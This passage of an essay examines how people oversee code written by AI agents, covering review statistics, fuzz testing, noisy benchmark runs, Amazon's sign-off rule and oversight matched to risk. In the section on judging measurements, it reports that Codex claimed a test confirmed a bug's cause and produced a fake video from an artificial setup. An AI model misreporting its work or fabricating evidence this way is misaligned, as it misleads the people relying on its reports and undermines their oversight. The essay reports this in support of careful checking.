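One of their code examples shows a scalability risk that neither tool's categories cover. In a vocabulary app, the method that creates a quiz reads every word at the chosen level from the database, shuffles them all and takes the first few. CodeScene flagged the method because two other methods repeat almost the same lines. Reading every word does little harm in this app, since a vocabulary list hardly grows. But if a shop used the same method to show ten random products from a catalog of a million, it would read the whole catalog for each visitor. A reviewer has to know which tables will grow to notice this risk.

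Other evidence, such as the LoLBench results, suggests that agents need help with design. When Luu asked several generations of models how to build an AI for a board game, they kept proposing approaches that failed. Claude Fable could work by itself only after 15 to 20 corrections.

Luu had no background in machine learning but still got an AI for the board game Azul to a superhuman level in about five hours of personal time. It helped that Luu looked for causes instead of patching symptoms. At one stage, the AI almost always opened in the second column. Luu swapped columns around during the training games, which improved the AI's play in general, whereas lowering the value of that column would have stopped only this habit. For a distributed database, where a mistake may surface only a year later, such general skill is probably not enough, and a team needs someone who has run one before.

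### Reviewing the code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular repositories. People took part in reviewing 16%, agents alone reviewed 23%, and the other 61% had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read that code without leaving a comment.

According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of humans' without any human review. Reviews of agents' pull requests were also less independent, because the only reviewer was more often the person behind the request.

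Studies disagree on whether agents' code takes more effort to review:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | 50.2% of agents' pull requests got no review comments, against 37.9% of humans' |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Agents' pull requests got more comments and merged faster, but the differences were negligible |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, across 278,790 review conversations |

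The second row comes from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites the third. The results may conflict because averages hide two very different groups. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend to either merge immediately or go through repeated failed revisions.

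None of these figures measures how long people spent reading. Time to merge includes waiting, and a reviewer can read for an hour and leave one comment.

There is also little evidence that reviewers find slow code by reading it. In the study of C++ at a large company, longer reviews did not seem to remove more inefficiency.

A Microsoft outage shows that experienced people can miss a fault that depends on load. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the company's initial report. In July 2026, Microsoft shipped a fix to the servers through which users reach Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The bug stayed in production worldwide for more than three months before it caused any trouble. In November, the company's office services went down for about a day (Roda, *When nobody checks the work*).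 Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

One case can't show how often review fails, and nobody counts the faulty locks that reviewers do find. Still, a team that expects review to catch scaling faults should point reviewers to the most useful places to look, which are probably database queries, transactions, locks and caches. Reviewers need enough experience with databases and concurrent programs to work out what happens if a thousand requests run the same line of code at once.

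### Can testing replace reading the code?

Luu is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed, largely because of a decade working at Centaur, a small processor design company with about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Engineers there asked for a code review only when something seemed especially tricky.

Instead, about 1,000 machines tested the designs around the clock. Roughly 80% of them generated and ran new random tests (fuzzing), and the rest repeated tests that had found bugs before. Luu recalls that Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and estimates that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person. This comparison relies on his recollections and isn't controlled. Centaur also spent about 55% of its effort on testing, far more than most software teams.

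Language models make such testing easier. In Luu's experience, a fuzzer written by a model usually finds real bugs within minutes. But as of June 2026, these fuzzers missed basic cases unless someone told the model how to vary and combine the inputs. Ordinary tests written by models are also weak, but according to the compiler engineer Em Chu, they are thorough enough to get a feature past human code reviewers.

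The argument holds for performance only if the tests also measure time, memory and behavior under load. Luu warns that when agents ship hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't constrain quickly gets worse. A team that stops reading code therefore needs load tests and numeric limits as well as a fuzzer.

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, takes the opposing view that the people who own a system have to understand its code. He argues that nobody can be responsible for something they don't understand, and that engineers need to understand the code to repair the system when the AI fails. He lists four kinds of software that don't strictly require reading the code: personal tools, proofs of concept, throwaway automation and AI used as a weapon. He says the effort for everything else should depend on how many people a failure would affect, how far it could spread, whether the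 team could contain it and how soon anyone would notice.

Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), which draws on hundreds of failures in more than 15 applications, offers some support for this view. People who don't read the code ask for changes based on what they see on the screen, while the agent works on the code. The lab blames this mismatch for hidden bugs and silent failures.

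Centaur is not a close match for a team of agents, because its engineers wrote the designs themselves. When they skipped review, only the author had read the code, but when a team skips review of an agent's code, it may be that nobody has read it. Engineers can also understand a system by measuring it. One who has seen its query plans, traces and load tests may know more about how it will behave than someone who has only read the source.

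Some supporters of agents also want to keep code review for now. Some readers took an earlier essay by the software engineer Charity Majors as advice to stop reviewing code immediately, but in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) denies recommending that.

### Judging the measurements

Human judgment makes the clearest difference when an agent reports its own results, as with Luu's regex engine. Two other cases show that some checks require little specialized knowledge.

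In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, claimed that a test confirmed it, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial setup made to imitate the bug.

Newer models also make mistakes that a person can spot at a glance. Claude Opus 4.8 produced an analysis in which one task used 514% of a resource, when the most it could use was 100%.

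Variation between runs is harder to spot. Luu tested "caveman mode", which makes an agent write in extremely short phrases and supposedly cuts the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) by up to 75%. These are the average costs of GPT-5.5 runs on one code-optimization task:

| Runs of each | Normal mode | Caveman mode | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.10 | $12.10 | 48% |
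| 2 | $40.38 | $12.45 | 69% |
| 50 | $24.21 | $17.97 | 26% |

Someone who stopped after two runs would have concluded that the advertised savings were about right. The results also differed between tasks and models, and caveman mode sometimes produced worse code. Luu decided it wasn't worth using.

The speed of the resulting code varied just as much. The standard deviation between GPT-5.5's runs was 0.075 on a scale where 1.0 means no speedup, which is larger than the 0.069 difference between the averages of the best and worst GPT setups. An engineer who ran each setup once would therefore learn almost nothing about which one writes faster code.

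Whoever judges such results needs to ask whether a number is possible, how much it varies and whether the test resembles real use. Answering these questions takes skill in experiment and statistics more than in programming. Knowledge of the field still helps. Luu's impression is that experts gain more from language models than beginners do, because they can tell a good result from one that only looks good.

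Agents can do part of the checking. When Luu asked them when a bug had been introduced, about half their explanations were wrong. Making the agents run code to test their explanations removed most of the errors. Even bad analyses can save time if someone corrects them. Luu estimates that one analysis would once have taken about two days. With an agent working in a loop, it took five minutes of Luu's attention over a few days, although every uncorrected part Luu looked at was wrong.

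### A survey on debugging and comprehension

A survey from 2026 suggests that many companies ship code before their engineers understand it. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports the main results:

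- 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.
- 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.
- Engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.
- 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it.

Undo has a commercial interest in these results because it sells debugging tools for coding agents. Its *Overcoming the limitations of coding agents in complex software systems* promises "100x faster diagnosis of production problems".

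The figures are also based on managers' answers, not records of working time. A manager can't easily know what share of the code a team fully understands, and an incident "linked to" AI tools may have had other causes. Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to code that engineers hadn't understood, but a survey like this can't establish the cause. More than nine in ten leaders reported serious defects, poorly optimized code or faults that had escaped testing, but that figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how common slow code was.

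### Company rules for AI-assisted changes

The best-known review rule comes from Amazon, whose website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Junior and mid-level engineers there now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report on a briefing note by senior vice president Dave Treadwell.

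It is unclear how far AI was to blame for the incidents at Amazon. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" in connection with a "trend of incidents". Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, mentions one recent outage related to AI-assisted coding. Amazon called its review of the website's availability "part of normal business".

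No published figures show whether the rule reduced outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that sign-off also adds work for a company that has laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. For scaling faults, the benefit probably depends on whether the senior engineer sees load-test results as well as the code.

Other organizations have chosen different rules. Debian, which makes a widely used version of Linux, voted against banning AI-generated code and made contributors responsible for reviewing and testing what they submit (Smith, 2026, *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*). GitHub took nearly the opposite approach to Amazon and now lets Copilot approve pull requests (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*).

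### Matching oversight to risk

The table applies this evidence to three kinds of software. It is an inference and has not been tested as a standard. It gives no hours or numbers of reviewers because no study supports specific figures.

| Human task | Internal report page | Public order service | Storage engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the load and criteria | Ask users how much data they need and how long they will wait | Set limits for peak orders, stored data and latency; describe sales of a single product | Specify data sizes, workloads, speed relative to an existing engine and what must survive a crash |
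| Choose the design | Keep the report's queries away from the database that takes orders | Decide how orders, stock and payments stay consistent when requests collide or fail | Decide on the data format, indexes, locking and recovery, after deciding whether to build an engine at all |
| Review the code | Check access rights and that the page only reads data | Read the queries, transactions and changes to tables | Read the query planner and the code for locking, logging and recovery |
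| Judge the measurements | Time the page once with a full-size copy of the data | Examine a load test with realistic, uneven traffic, then the first hours of a gradual release | Have someone else rerun the tests at several data sizes, with many clients, forced crashes and a holdout workload |

Suppose five managers open the report page each morning and wait 20 seconds for it. Together they lose less than two minutes a day, and an agent can speed up the page if anyone complains. The serious risk is that the report will slow the shop by scanning a large table in the database that also handles customers' orders. Running the report on a copy of the database removes most of that risk. Any competent developer can make this decision, and nobody has to read the rest of the code closely.

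The order service needs someone who understands transactions. If two customers try to buy the last item at once, the service has to reject one of them without charging that customer. An agent can write the code, but people have to decide what should happen if the payment succeeds and the order then fails. They also have to supply the load figures, such as the 25 orders a second calculated above, and make sure the load test includes a sale in which everyone wants the same product.

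A storage engine needs specialists for all four tasks, because its faults affect every application that runs on it and can destroy data. Someone who knew databases could have found the SQLite rewrite's table scans by checking one query's plan. A person had to know the benchmark to notice that SpecDB's throughput result meant little.

The three columns roughly follow Ng's ordering, in which infrastructure work needs more care than ordinary applications. But the amount of oversight should depend on how people use the software. If the company opens the report page to all its customers, the page needs much the same checks as the order service, even if its code hasn't changed.
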